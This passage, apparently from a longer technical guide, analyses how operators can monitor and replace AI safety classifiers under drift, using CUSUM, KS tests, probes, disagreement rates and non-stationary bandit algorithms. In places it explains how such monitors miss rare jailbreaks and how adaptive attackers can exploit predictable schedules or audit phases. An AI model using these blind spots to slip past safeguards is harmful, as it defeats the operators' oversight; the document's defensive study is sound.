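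The logarithm of the money is the CUSUM total without the resets. After 5,000 labels without a rise in the error rate, it falls to about −84. If the error rate then rose to 10%, the total would take about 4,000 more labels to return to zero. CUSUM avoids this wait by resetting, but it will eventually raise a false alarm.

A bound on the average error rate since the start of the running phase has the same weakness, because old results dilute new ones. Lamaakal and colleagues therefore compute a new bound for each window of recent items, using labels for a uniform random sample of that window. They divide δ among the windows too, and by the hundredth window, the margin for 1,000 labels has grown to 11.6 points.

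Drift2Act stops making automatic predictions whenever its upper bound on the error rate exceeds a limit, which was 20% in the experiments. In tests on three streams of images, with labels arriving 50 steps late, the true error rate was above the limit in 0, 1 and 0 steps, compared with 46, 63 and 52 for a system that raised alarms but did not act on them.

Most of that difference comes from acting on the evidence. A fairer comparison is with a version of Drift2Act that acted without the bound, which exceeded the limit in 7, 11 and 8 steps across the three streams. With the bound, alarms came one step later in every stream. The reported costs may leave out the labels used for the bound. At the paper's price per label, the whole cost for the first stream would cover fewer than 500 labels, and bringing the bound below 20% for a single window takes about 180 even if the model makes no errors.

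### Why a change in inputs is weak evidence

Most monitoring without labels looks for changes in the inputs or in the model's outputs. *MLDemon* (Ginart, Zhang and Zou, 2022) uses automated content moderation as its example and argues that a change in inputs is neither necessary nor sufficient for a loss of accuracy.

A change in the rules can make verdicts wrong while the prompts and scores stay the same, so no statistic based on the prompts and scores can reveal the errors. A change in inputs can also be too small to see. If one prompt in 2,000 uses a new jailbreak and the model gives it a low score, the overall distribution of scores will hardly change.

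A change in the inputs is not sufficient evidence that the safeguard model has become less accurate, because a model can handle unfamiliar inputs well. When a chatbot becomes popular with novelists, the prompts change a great deal, but the safeguard model may judge them as accurately as the old ones, or more accurately if they are easier.

### Watching the scores

*Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) reports the largest of these tests on safeguard models. The monitor compares the latest 100 or 200 scores with a stored reference sample, using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic. This is the largest difference, across all possible cutoffs, between the share of reference scores below the cutoff and the share of recent scores below it. If 90% of the reference scores but only 60% of recent ones are below 0.1, the statistic is at least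 0.3.

The experiment covered four classifiers: Llama Guard 3, Google's ShieldGemma and two smaller models based on DeBERTa. Each test stream had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 items of a different kind, such as paraphrased harmful requests, prompts in Singlish or known jailbreaks. Leong ran the monitor on 50 streams without any change, recorded its highest value on each, and set the alarm threshold at the 97th percentile of those values.

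The monitor raised an alarm in all 800 test streams. Leong counted 694 of them (86.8%) as valid detections, because the alarm came after the change and the monitor raised none in a matching stream without a change. With a window of 100 scores, valid alarms came an average of 39.7 items after the change. False-alarm rates on the unchanged streams ranged from 2.0% to 9.5%, depending on the classifier.

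An alarm after 40 items is much faster than one after 44,600, but the two detect different things. In Leong's streams, the prompts changed from harmless to mostly harmful, so the scores of a safeguard model that was working well should have risen sharply. Leong warns that the test measures detection of a constructed change in scores, not a loss of accuracy.

One of the five conditions used long, harmless texts with harmful passages hidden in them, but the software cut off each text after 1,000 characters. In 200 of the 300 texts, the classifiers therefore received only harmless material, so there was no harmful content for them to miss. The monitor still raised its alarm, after 25 to 47 items on average.

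Live traffic also rarely changes so completely. In a simulation, the KS monitor detected the change in at least 80% of trials only once about 20% of the traffic was of the new kind. CUSUM applied to the scores could detect the change when only 4% of the traffic was new, after about 930 items. The simulation favoured both methods because it drew scores from a simple bell curve and started each monitor at the exact moment of the change.

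Variety in harmless prompts can cause many false alarms. When Leong mixed harmless prompts from five sources, including code and creative writing, the KS monitor's false-alarm rate for one classifier rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Setting the threshold on a sample of the mixed traffic lowered the rate to 2.6%. CUSUM raised false alarms almost every time in one run, but its rate barely changed in another, and Leong did not find out why.

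The classifiers also differed in how quickly their scores revealed a change. For paraphrased requests, the average delay was 28 items with DeBERTa and 70 with Llama Guard 3. An operator who switches to a new incumbent therefore needs a new reference sample and threshold.

### Watching disagreements

An operator who keeps one challenger running in shadow can also monitor how often it disagrees with the incumbent. Each disagreement means that one of the two is wrong, so the disagreement rate cannot exceed the sum of their error rates.

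An incumbent might be wrong on 5% of items and a challenger on 7%, with the two disagreeing on 6%. If the disagreement rate rises to 18%, their error rates must add up to at least 18%, compared with 12% before. The operator then knows that at least one model has become less accurate on current traffic, without labeling any of that traffic. A rise to 9% would not be proof by itself, but it would be a good reason to look more closely.

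Because every item provides data, the operator learns of such a rise quickly. CUSUM would detect an increase from 6% to 9% after about 1,300 items, which is less than 20 minutes of traffic for a service that handles 100,000 items a day. Running the challenger on only one item in ten would save computing power and still raise an alarm within a few hours.

The disagreement rate does not show which model got worse. It also misses errors that the incumbent and challenger share, as does labeling only the cases where they disagree. A challenger from a different developer, trained on different data, is less likely to share the incumbent's mistakes.

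### Estimating whether each verdict is right

A more direct approach is to train a second model to estimate the probability that each verdict is wrong. If those probabilities are calibrated, meaning that about 4% of the verdicts with an estimated error probability of 4% are wrong, the operator could average them to get the error rate without labelling anything.

Sandoval and Topcu's method uses probes, small linear models that read a safeguard model's internal state. One probe handles "safe" verdicts, which are wrong only if the model missed something harmful, and another handles "unsafe" verdicts, which are wrong only if it blocked something harmless. They prove the statement about averages, but note that it holds only while the probes are calibrated to current traffic. The operator most needs the estimate during drift, but drift can break the calibration and make the estimate less reliable.

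For this reason, the monitor counts the verdicts whose estimated probability of being right is below 50%, and those for which it is below 95%, instead of treating the average as an error rate. It applies a version of CUSUM to these counts and raises an alarm if such verdicts stay more frequent than they were in 2,000 items of normal traffic.

They tested the monitor on Llama Guard 3 with ten kinds of harmful content that the probes had not seen in training. Each kind's share of the traffic rose steadily from zero to 30% over 19,000 items. The monitor raised an alarm in all 100 runs, typically when the share had reached 11.5%, about 7,300 items after the rise began. Llama Guard 3 did miss much of this content, so these alarms are better evidence than Leong's that a monitor can detect lost accuracy. A language model supplied the verdicts treated as correct, but it agreed with human labels on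 93% of the items in this dataset.

On normal traffic, 14 of 90 streams produced a false alarm. At that rate, a service with 100,000 items a day would have nearly one false alarm a day. A KS monitor that used only the model's scores also detected all 100 changes, typically at a share of 13.4%, and had no false alarms. The probes raised the alarm about 1,200 items earlier but gave more false alarms, so they have no clear advantage.

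Sandoval and Topcu also introduced several kinds of harmful content one after another, updating the probes and the reference rates after each alarm. In two of five such sequences, a later kind, fraud in one and material harm in the other, caused no alarm because the reference traffic already contained so much harmful content that the counts did not change. Traffic was labelled only after an alarm, so nobody could tell how much harmful content got through.

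Probes need access to the model's internal state, which a hosted service such as omni-moderation does not provide. In *CorrectGuard*, Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (2026) instead use a separate model that sees only the text and the verdict. They designed it for services whose privacy rules forbid people to read users' prompts. They tested it on Granite Guardian (a safeguard model from IBM), Qwen3Guard and gpt-oss-safeguard, using 13 datasets. They treated each dataset in turn as the unfamiliar traffic and took the training examples from the other 12.

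GPT-5.4, a general-purpose language model, gave the best results when it had instructions and ten labelled examples. In 84% of cases, it correctly judged whether Granite Guardian's verdict was right, while trusting every verdict would have been correct in only 58%. For gpt-oss-safeguard, the figures were 83% and 69%. For Qwen3Guard, the best version raised the average from 68% to 79%, but it helped on only 6 of the 13 datasets.

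GPT-5.4 gave only yes-or-no answers, so Faulkner and colleagues used smaller models to test estimated probabilities. Even in the best case, the stated confidence differed from the actual accuracy by about 21 points on average. A monitor cannot use estimates that far off to detect a five-point rise in the error rate.

The same estimates were much better at ranking verdicts. When Faulkner and colleagues sorted gpt-oss-safeguard's verdicts by one model's estimates, those in the top fifth were right about 37 percentage points more often than those in the bottom fifth. An operator allowed to label live traffic could use such a ranking to choose which items to audit more heavily. Because the ranking model reads the text, it may find some confident misses that sampling by the safeguard's own score would not.

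### Combining cheap signals with audits

Ginart and colleagues prove that buying labels only when one of these signals changes has no useful worst-case guarantee, whichever signal is used. If accuracy falls but the signal does not change, the operator keeps relying on an old estimate that can become badly wrong, no matter how slow the drift is.

Labelling in regular batches does have a guarantee. By the same reasoning that gave the fourth root for the schedule, keeping the accuracy estimate within ε requires labelling roughly d/ε³ of the traffic, ignoring constants and logarithms. If accuracy drifts by one point per 10,000 items, keeping the estimate within 5 points requires labelling about 0.8% of the traffic, and keeping it within 2 points requires about 12.5%. If drift is a hundred times slower, 2 points requires only about 0.125%.

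The lowest possible sum of labelling cost and estimation error grows with the fourth root of d, the same rate as for the operator's schedule. Ginart and colleagues prove that no policy can do better in the worst case, even with a signal.

In easier cases, a signal can still reduce the number of labels needed. MLDemon starts by labeling batches at regular intervals and records how well the signal has predicted past changes in measured accuracy. It lengthens the interval only if those predictions have been good and the signal now indicates little change. If the operator only needs to know whether accuracy is above some limit, it also waits longer when the last estimate was far from that limit. An operator could use scores, disagreements or estimated correctness in the same way, postponing an audit only when the signal indicates little change and has tracked accuracy through several earlier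 changes.

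## Deciding when to compare again and when to switch

Audits of the incumbent can show that it has become less accurate, but not that a challenger has improved. Suppose the incumbent is right on 95% of items all year, and in June a vendor releases an update that raises a challenger's accuracy from 92% to 97%. The incumbent's audit results look the same in July as in May, but the operator now makes two more errors per hundred items than it would with the challenger.

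To notice such a change, the operator has to keep collecting results on models that currently look worse, which bandit theorists call forced exploration. In an ordinary bandit problem, this means letting an inferior model decide some real items. An operator who runs these models in shadow mode, where their outputs are recorded but not acted on, pays only for labels and computing.

### How often to check the challengers

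Suppose a change every L items leaves some challenger ahead of the incumbent by g, and the operator checks the challengers on a share q of all items. Detecting a lead of g takes about 1/g² labels, which take 1/(qg²) items to collect. The incumbent makes g extra errors per item in that time, or 1/(qg) in total. The checks between one change and the next cost cqL, so

loss per change ≈ 1/(qg) + cqL.

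The sum is smallest when its two parts are equal, which happens at q = 1/√(cgL).

If c is 1, g is 0.05 and L is 1,000,000, the best rate is about 0.45%, which means labeling about one item in 224. The operator needs 400 labels to detect the lead, which takes about 89,000 items, and the incumbent makes about 4,500 extra errors in that time. Labeling adds about another 4,500, counting each label as one error, for a total of about 9,000 per change. If the operator never checked, the incumbent would make up to 50,000 extra errors per change.

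Checking is worthwhile only if the lead lasts long enough. At the best checking rate, the total loss is 2√(cL/g), which is less than the loss from never checking, gL, only if L is more than 4c/g³. With c at 1, a 5-point lead must last more than 32,000 items, and a 2-point lead more than 500,000.

A rough guess at g is good enough. If the operator sets q for a 5-point lead and the true lead is 2 points, the total is about 15,700, compared with 14,100 at the best rate.

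The figure of 1/g² labels leaves out the constant and logarithmic factors that keep false alarms rare. If detection takes b/g² labels, the best rate, the delay and the loss all grow by a factor of √b. Published algorithms often set b to about 2 ln T, where T is the total number of items. For a million items, b is about 28, which raises the rate to 2.4%. The delay rises to 470,000 items and the total loss to 47,000, so checking is hardly better than doing nothing.

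An operator who can run models in shadow can avoid most of this penalty by labelling only the items on which the models disagree. Suppose the incumbent and the improved challenger disagree on 10% of items, and the challenger is right on three-quarters of those, which gives it a 5-point lead. A CUSUM total on the labelled disagreements, with the cautious threshold of ln(10,000), would detect the move from an even split after about 70 disagreements, or 700 checked items. If running the models costs little, c falls to about 0.1. The best plan is then to check 1.9% of items and label a tenth of those checked. The delay is about 37,500 items, and the extra errors and the labels each cost about 1,900.

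### AdSwitch

The formula for q requires L, which the operator does not know. Auer, Gajane and Ortner (2019), in *Adaptively Tracking the Best Bandit Arm*, introduced AdSwitch, the first algorithm with a nearly optimal regret bound that does not need to know the number of changes in advance. It works in episodes:

1. **Estimate.** Put every candidate in a set called GOOD, and use the candidates in this set in turn.
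2. **Eliminate.** Remove a candidate when its average result over some stretch of the episode is further below the best remaining candidate's than chance could explain. Record the gap at that moment.
3. **Run the best.** Continue with the candidates still in GOOD, which will eventually be the best one or a few that are nearly tied.
4. **Recheck.** At each item, decide at random whether to start testing a removed candidate again. Tests come in several lengths, and a test for a change of size d lasts until the candidate has judged about 1/d² items.
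5. **Restart.** If any candidate's new results differ clearly from its old ones, discard all the results and begin a new episode with every candidate in GOOD.

In slides that explain the method by Auer and colleagues, the algorithm starts a test for a change of size d with probability d√(ℓ/(KT)) at each item, where ℓ is the episode number. If T is ten million, K is four and ℓ is ten, it tests each removed candidate for a 5-point change about once every 40,000 items, using 400 items each time, and for a 20-point change about once every 10,000 items, using 25. Large changes do more damage per item and are quicker to detect, so frequent short tests suit them. The full version includes logarithmic factors that make the tests about 32 times as long and a quarter as frequent.

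ℓ rises with every restart, so the algorithm tests more often after it has found many changes. It uses ℓ, its own record of those changes, in place of L, which it does not know.

These tests take up about 1/(d√(KL)) of the traffic. Apart from the number of candidates, this matches the operator's formula with c replaced by g, because the only loss from a check in an ordinary bandit problem is the accuracy given up by using a worse option. Each change adds a loss of about √L from checks and √L from delay. With N changes in T items, L is T/N and the total loss is of order √(NT).

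The proven bound for AdSwitch has the same form. For K candidates and N changes over T items, its expected regret is at most of order √(K(N + 1)T log T). Quadrupling the number of changes roughly doubles this bound. If the number of changes stays fixed while traffic grows, the average regret per item shrinks towards zero. No algorithm can improve on this rate by more than the logarithmic factor, even if it knows the number of changes. With high probability, AdSwitch never restarts without a real change.

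An operator who buys labels cannot count on this rate, because a label costs the same however small the lead is. The loss per change is the smaller of gL and 2√(cL/g), and it is largest when g is (4c/L)^(1/3). With a million items between changes and c = 1, the loss is largest at a lead of 1.6 points, where it is equivalent to about 16,000 errors per change whether or not the operator looks for the lead. Over N changes, the worst-case loss grows in proportion to N^(1/3) × T^(2/3) instead of √(NT).

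### Which changes justify a restart

AdSwitch restarts after any clear change in a candidate's results, including changes that do not affect the choice. If harder prompts lower all four candidates' accuracy by ten points, the best candidate stays the same, and a new comparison would waste labels. *A New Look at Dynamic Regret for Non-Stationary Stochastic Bandits* (Abbasi-Yadkori, György and Lazić, 2022) modifies AdSwitch to look for a change of the best candidate. The modified algorithm, ArmSwitch, compares the candidates with each other and restarts only after it has eliminated all of them. Its regret bound has the same form as AdSwitch's, but N counts only the times when a different candidate becomes the best.

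Some of those changes are still too brief to matter. In *Tracking Most Significant Arm Switches in Bandits*, Suk and Kpotufe (2021) call a candidate unsafe once its accumulated loss against the best candidate reaches √(Kr) over some stretch of r items. A significant shift occurs when every candidate has become unsafe since the last such shift. If the incumbent becomes unsafe but another candidate has stayed safe, the operator should switch to that candidate without restarting the comparison.

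If a challenger leads by a constant g, the incumbent becomes unsafe after K/g² items. With four candidates, that is 1,600 items for a 5-point lead and 10,000 for a 2-point lead. A small service may therefore not need to respond to a burst of jailbreaks that gives a challenger a 5-point lead for an hour. The threshold is sensible because confirming such a lead takes about as many items, so the lead would be gone by the time the operator could act on it.

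Suk and Kpotufe's algorithm, META, eliminates candidates and occasionally brings all of them back for a stretch called a replay. At each item, a replay of m items begins with probability 1/√(m × age of the episode), and it can detect an average gap of about 1/√m. A million items into an episode, a 100-item replay starts about once every 10,000 items and can detect a 10-point gap, while a 10,000-item replay starts about once every 100,000 items and can detect a 1-point gap.

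META's regret is at most of order √(K(N + 1)T) times a logarithmic factor, where N now counts only significant shifts. META also achieves the optimal rate for a variation budget without being given the budget. The logarithmic factor in the main theorem is log³ T, which is about 2,600 for a million items. Even if the unstated constant is 1 and nothing changes, the bound for four candidates exceeds one error per item until T reaches about 200 million. Suk and Kpotufe describe a variant with much smaller logarithms.

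For an operator who runs models in shadow, the idea behind these algorithms, tracking the difference between two candidates, is more useful than the algorithms themselves. Labelled disagreements measure that difference. When traffic becomes equally hard for both models, the share of disagreements in which each is right may not change, so a running total based on that share raises fewer unnecessary alarms than one based on each model's accuracy.

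### MASTER and its practical limits

*Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning without Prior Knowledge* (Wei and Luo, 2021) proposed a more general solution called MASTER, which adds change detection to almost any algorithm that works well in a stable environment. MASTER randomly schedules copies of the algorithm that run for different lengths of time, and always follows the shortest copy scheduled for the current moment. It uses short copies to detect large changes and long copies to detect small ones.

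Each copy produces an optimistic estimate of the best available result, and MASTER applies two tests to it. If a copy's actual results are well above an earlier estimate, some option must have improved. If results since the start of the current block are well below the estimates, the options must have become worse. MASTER restarts in either case. Wei and Luo claim that its regret is of order √(NT) or V^(1/3) × T^(2/3), whichever is lower, and that it does not need to be given the number of changes N or the variation budget V. They report that restarting at fixed intervals gives N^(1/3) × T^(2/3) at best.

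*Is Prior-Free Black-Box Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning Feasible?* (Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli, 2024) calculates how large a difference must be to count as "well above" or "well below". For a million items, the threshold is at least about 16 for the test for improvement and about 5 for the test for decline. Results lie between 0 and 1, so neither difference can exceed 1 and neither test can ever raise an alarm.

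They prove that both tests can work only if the planned number of steps is at least 1.24 billion. By itself, the test for decline could in principle raise an alarm from about 80 million steps. With Wei and Luo's settings for two options, the minimum is 143 billion. If the measured differences can only reach 0.1, which would be typical of safeguard models with accuracies between 90% and 100%, the minimum rises to about 313 billion. A service with 100,000 items a day would need more than 8,000 years to receive that many.

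Without working tests, MASTER restarts only on a random schedule. Its regret bound is also uninformative for runs of up to 4 × 10¹⁴ steps, because it exceeds the number of steps. In simulations with sudden changes, methods that used standard change detectors consistently had lower regret than MASTER.

The criticism shows that a method can have an optimal growth rate but constants so large that it never does what it was designed to do. It is not an argument against restarting when something changes. Before using any published trigger, an operator should calculate whether it could raise an alarm on the expected amount of traffic.

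### Detection Augmented Learning

In *Detection Augmented Learning In Non-Stationary Bandit Environments*, the same research group (Gerogiannis, Huang and colleagues, 2026) replaces MASTER's tests with a standard change detector. Their method combines three separate parts: the detector, a bandit algorithm for stable conditions and a timetable for forced exploration. They also report an error in MASTER's regret analysis that invalidates its published proof, which would leave MASTER without its theoretical guarantee as well.

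Detection Augmented Learning (DAL) repeats a simple cycle:

1. Try each option in a small test set once, whatever the bandit algorithm recommends, and add the results to that option's history.
2. For every possible date of a change, compare the option's average before and after it. If some difference is too large to be chance, clear all histories and restart the bandit algorithm.
3. Otherwise, let the bandit algorithm choose until the next round of forced tests.

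Forced tests become more frequent after each restart, as in AdSwitch. Under sudden changes, DAL's regret bound is about what the bandit algorithm would lose if it were restarted at each true change, plus a similar term for the forced tests. The guarantee holds only if changes are large enough to detect and far enough apart for the detector to collect results between them.

That second condition is severe at practical scales. For four candidates and a million items, the theorem's timetable forces a test of each candidate only once every 760,000 items, whereas the operator's formula gave one item in 224. A detector that needs dozens of results could not work with so few, so the theorem is no more useful to the operator at this scale than MASTER's was.

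DAL nevertheless did well in experiments, because the version that Gerogiannis and colleagues tested on finite sets of options also monitors the results of the bandit algorithm's own choices. They ran it for 50,000 rounds on nine kinds of bandit problem, with either sudden changes (about 660, 76 or 9 on average) or gradual drift. Overall, it had lower regret than the competing methods, including some that received information about the changes in advance. Its advantage was largest when stable periods were long and shrank when changes were frequent, because it missed more of them. It was also best or close to best on nine real datasets, which included news clicks, share prices and sensor readings, but none involved safeguard models.

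DAL did less well when drift was fast. In simulations where the best option moved in small random steps, DAL beat a method that gives recent results more weight and was given the true amount of variation. At the smallest steps, that method's regret was 7.3 times as high as DAL's in one setting and 3.4 times as high in another. With larger steps, it did better than DAL in two of the three settings. A detector compares stable periods before and after a change, and fast drift leaves no stable periods to compare.

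Another experiment compared ways of choosing which option to test next, using only the results of forced tests, evidently on a denser timetable. Testing all options at the same rate detected an average of 13.1 of 15.7 changes in a million rounds, with a mean delay of 7,482 rounds. Testing an option more often when its results hinted at a change detected 13.9, cut the mean delay to 3,288 rounds, and lowered regret by 13%. Over 50,000 rounds, it also shortened the delay but did not improve regret. An operator could copy this by giving extra labels to any challenger that has recently started to win more disagreements, as long as every challenger still gets some.

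### What switching costs

Reliable evidence that a challenger is better doesn't always justify a switch, because the new incumbent needs its own cutoff or policy text, a new reference sample for monitoring, and tests with the rest of the system. If all this work counts as much as 1,000 errors, a challenger that makes 2 fewer errors per 100 items has to keep that lead for 50,000 items to make up for it.

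In bandit theory, switching costs matter far more when an operator sees only the running model's results. *Bandits with Switching Costs* (Dekel, Ding and colleagues, 2013) studies a learner that incurs a fixed loss each time it changes options. Over T rounds with K options, its regret against the best single option is of order √(T log K) if it sees every option's result, the same as without switching costs, but rises to order T^(2/3) if it sees only the chosen option's result.

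The difference arises because the second learner has to switch in order to learn. It can switch less often by keeping each choice for a block of B items. If each switch counts as one error, switching then adds up to T/B errors. Longer blocks also slow its learning, and the regret from that is of order √(KTB). The sum is smallest when B is about (T/K)^(1/3), which gives a total of order K^(1/3) × T^(2/3). For four candidates and a million items, that is about 16,000 errors, ignoring constants, compared with about 1,200 for a learner that sees every result, as an operator does with shadow running.

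Gan (2026), in *Optimal Bandits with Switching Costs*, shows that operators who cannot use shadow running can still do somewhat better than simple blocks. Gan's algorithm switches between two options at a random moment within a block, then compares the average results just before and after the switch, over stretches of 1, 2, 4, 8 and more items. Results closest to the switch count most because they fall into every stretch. This makes the comparison fairer, because the difficulty of the traffic has had the least time to change between them.

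The improvement divides the T^(2/3) rate by a factor of order (log T)^(2/3), and Gan proves that no method can beat this by more than a constant factor. An operator who has to compare models live could apply the same principle by switching at random times and giving most weight to the traffic around each switch.

### Margins, cooldowns and rollback

A margin is the lead that a challenger must show before it replaces the incumbent. Without one, chance alone causes switches. Suppose two models are equally accurate, and each week the operator labels 77 items on which they disagree and runs whichever model was right more often. The winner will change about half the time, causing about 26 pointless switches a year. Requiring the challenger to be right on at least 47 of the 77 reduces that to about two a year.

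The margin should also cover the loss from switching, measured in errors. A simple rule is to switch only if the lowest plausible lead, multiplied by the number of items until the next likely switch, exceeds that loss. Suppose a challenger wins 51 of 77 disagreements in a sample of 1,280 items. Its measured lead is about 2 points, and the lower end of a one-sided 95% interval is about 0.8 points. If the loss from switching is 1,000 errors and the operator expects to run the winner for 200,000 items, the lead must exceed 0.5 points, so the operator should switch. For 100,000 items, the lead must exceed 1 point, so it is better to collect more labels first.

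Missing the margin is therefore not a reason to reject a challenger for good. Digalakis, Pérignon and colleagues (2025), in *The Challenger*, study a lender that can switch to a new credit-scoring model, discard it or keep evaluating it. The new model improves with more training data. Rules that acted on each early estimate sometimes discarded promising challengers because the estimates were noisy. A rule that projected the recent trend forward was more stable and came close to the value of a decision made with full knowledge. They also find that a slowly improving challenger may not be worth further evaluation, even if it would eventually win.

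A finished safeguard model does not improve, so the trend matters only for challengers that the operator or a vendor is still training. Discarding a model on early results is risky whether or not it is still being trained.

After a switch, a cooldown sets a minimum time before another challenger can replace the new incumbent. This gives late labels time to arrive and lets the operator rebuild the monitoring. A winner's measured lead also tends to be too high, because luck helped it win, and the cooldown allows for this. But a cooldown prolongs the effect of a mistaken switch. If the new model is really 5 percentage points worse, it will make 5,000 more errors over a cooldown of 100,000 items.

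The remedy is to let the operator roll back to the previous model during the cooldown. The operator keeps the old model running in shadow with its settings saved, and labels a random sample of the cases where the two models disagree. One workable rule is to roll back once the old model has been correct on five more of the labeled cases than the new one.

If the new model really wins two-thirds of disagreements, the chance that this rule ever reverses the switch is (1/2)⁵, or about 3%. If the old model wins two-thirds instead, the rollback takes about 15 labels on average. At a 6% disagreement rate, 15 labels require only about 250 items, so the operator should spread the sample over at least a full day. The rule should end with the cooldown, because even if the models were equally good, the old one would eventually get five wins ahead by chance.

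Rollback does not always work, because a vendor may withdraw the old version of a hosted model, or a change in the rules may have made the old incumbent's policy wrong. In those cases the operator needs a larger margin before switching.

### Clocks, alarms and mixed triggers

The remaining decision is what should start a new comparison. It can be a clock, which starts one after a fixed number of items or days, or an alarm, which starts one when results change. The table compares the two for cases where a decline or an improvement is large enough to matter.

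| Trigger | If the incumbent gets worse | If a challenger gets better | Cost while nothing changes | What theory says about N changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clock | Found at the next comparison | Found at the next comparison | A full comparison every interval | Order N^(1/3) × T^(2/3) at best, according to Wei and Luo |
| Alarm on the incumbent only | Found after the detection delay | Not found | Audits | No useful limit on regret, since a better challenger can go unnoticed |
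| Alarm with forced checks | Found after the detection delay | Found after about 1/(qg²) items | Audits and checks of challengers | Order √(NT) for Auer and colleagues, ignoring K and logarithms, but only if results are free |
| Mixed: alarm plus a latest date | Found by the alarm or the clock | Found by the next planned comparison at the latest | Audits and less frequent comparisons | No published bound for the operator's version |

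Comparing at fixed intervals works better than its theoretical rate suggests. In the example at the start of this section, detecting a 5-point lead took 400 labels spread over 89,000 items. If the operator instead buys the 400 labels in one batch every 89,000 items, the average wait is half as long, because the change is as likely to come late in the interval as early. The best interval is then about 126,000 items, and the total loss per change falls from about 9,000 to about 6,300. This assumes that 400 labels are enough to settle each comparison.

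Comparing models on a fixed schedule works poorly when the incumbent fails suddenly and badly. If its error rate jumps from 5% to 20%, an average wait of 63,000 items causes about 9,500 extra errors. Auditing 0.3% of the traffic would raise an alarm after about 22,000 items and 3,300 extra errors. The audits require 3,000 labels per million items, so at c = 1 they are worthwhile if such a jump happens at least once every two million items.

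For most operators, a mixed trigger is therefore the sensible choice. Scheduled comparisons find challengers that have improved, and the audit alarm catches sudden failures between comparisons. If the challengers also score the audited items, the same labels can reveal a large improvement early. Operators should also start a comparison immediately when a vendor releases a new version, the rules change, they launch in a new country or a promising new model comes out. They know about these events at once, so waiting for statistical evidence would only add delay.

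## When running one chosen model is the wrong plan

Every version of the schedule so far ends with one model judging all the traffic until the next comparison. That plan assumes the traffic would have been the same under another model, that one candidate is best for nearly every item, that the operator has to follow a single verdict, and that at least one candidate is good enough. When one of these fails, buying more labels or changing the timetable won't help much.

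### When attackers respond to the choice

Theorists call an opponent oblivious if the items it sends don't depend on what the learner has done, and adaptive if they can depend on it. Most users behave like an oblivious opponent, since they don't know which safeguard model is running. Attackers are adaptive because they repeat whatever gets through.

Suppose attackers can choose between two types of attack, and the operator between two models. The table gives the share of attacks that get through.

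| | Model A judges | Model B judges |
|---|---|---|
| Attack type 1 | 10% | 50% |
| Attack type 2 | 30% | 20% |

If the operator always runs A, attackers settle on type 2 and 30% of attacks get through. If the operator always runs B, they settle on type 1 and 50% get through, so A is the better single choice. Shadow running will not show this. While A runs, nearly all attacks are type 2, and B looks better by 10 points. Once the operator switches to B, attackers change to type 1, and A looks better by 40 points. An operator who follows these comparisons keeps switching. If each model runs half the time, about 40% of attacks get through, compared with 30% from always running A.

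The operator can do better than A alone by drawing a model at random for each item. If p is the probability of using A, type 1 gets through in 10p + 50(1 − p) = 50 − 40p percent of cases and type 2 in 30p + 20(1 − p) = 20 + 10p percent. Attackers will use whichever type gets through more often, so the best p makes the two rates equal, at 26% when p = 0.6. No other way of picking one model per item can guarantee a lower rate, because attackers who use type 1 in a fifth of their attempts and type 2 in the rest get 26% of all attempts past either model.

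The gain disappears if attackers can predict the draw. Suppose the operator runs A for the first 18 days of each month and B for the other 12. The split is still 60 to 40, but attackers can use type 2 against A and type 1 against B, so 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 50 = 38% of attacks get through. Attackers who can predict the identification phase can also stay away during it, in which case the operator compares the models on ordinary traffic alone and may choose B. Random start dates and random audits throughout the running phase make this harder.

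Mixing increases errors on ordinary traffic. If 1% of items are attacks and A is 2 percentage points more accurate on the rest, giving B 40% of the items adds about 0.8 errors per 100 items and stops 0.04 more attacks, so mixing is worthwhile only if a missed attack is at least 20 times as bad as an ordinary error. The right mixture also depends on numbers the operator can only estimate. If type 1 actually gets past B 60% of the time, the 60–40 mixture lets 30% of type 1 through and is no better than A alone. Repeated attempts at the same item should go to the same model, or attackers could resubmit it until they reach the weaker one.

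### What Exp3 guarantees against an adaptive opponent

Exp3, the algorithm that the batch method restarts to cope with drift, draws models at random in proportion to their weights, so it can find a good mixture without knowing the table. *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (Arora, Dekel and Tewari, 2012) states that its regret over T items and K candidates is at most √(7TK ln K), even if the opponent adapts. For two models and 100,000 labelled attacks, the bound is about 1 percentage point. Whatever mix of the two types the attackers send, at least one model alone would let through no more than 26%, so Exp3 lets through at most about 27% on average.

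However, this kind of regret compares the learner with a single option facing the items that the opponent actually sent. If the operator runs B throughout, the attackers use type 1, and A would have stopped all but 10% of those attacks, so the regret is 40 points. But if the operator had run A, the attackers would have used type 2, so the real loss from choosing B is only 20 points. Arora and colleagues call this second quantity policy regret, which is the learner's loss minus the loss from using the best single option from the start, with the opponent reacting to that option. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) argues that ordinary regret has no natural interpretation when the opponent adapts, although in the example it still gives a useful limit on how many attacks get through.

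No algorithm can keep policy regret low against every adaptive opponent. Any algorithm chooses some option, say B, in the first round with a probability p above zero. Suppose the opponent sets every loss to 0 in that round, then sets every later loss to 1 if the first choice was B and to 0 if it was not. Over T rounds, the algorithm's expected loss is about pT, while always choosing another option would lose nothing. With four options, at least one has a first-round probability of 25% or more, so the policy regret can be about a quarter of an error per item however long the algorithm runs. Ordinary regret is zero because all the options have the same loss within each round. An operator would face something similar if one week of weak protection attracted a group of attackers who never left.

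Another opponent in the same paper defeats Exp3 specifically, by copying its calculations and setting each option's loss to the probability that Exp3 chooses it. With four options, Exp3 moves towards equal probabilities and loses about 0.25 per round, whereas staying with any one option would bring the average loss towards zero.

Policy regret can be limited if the opponent reacts only to the last few choices. Each choice is kept for a block of items longer than the opponent's memory, and Exp3 receives the block's average loss as a single result. With T items, K models, a memory of r items and blocks of b items, the policy regret is at most √(7TbK ln K) + Tr/b + b. With the best block length, this bound grows in proportion to T^(2/3), the same rate as for switching costs, which are the simplest case of a loss that depends on the previous choice.

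For a million items and four candidates, the bound is about 0.14 per item if the opponent remembers 10 items and 0.64 if it remembers 1,000. Both bounds are too large to choose between models that differ by a few points. Running models in blocks is still useful, because a live trial that outlasts the attackers' reaction measures how a model performs after they react, which shadow running cannot. An operator who suspects a reaction can run each model in several blocks at random times, ignore the first part of each block, and compare the losses in the rest. The rollback rule for cooldowns is unsafe here, because it compares the new incumbent with a shadow model that the attackers have stopped targeting.

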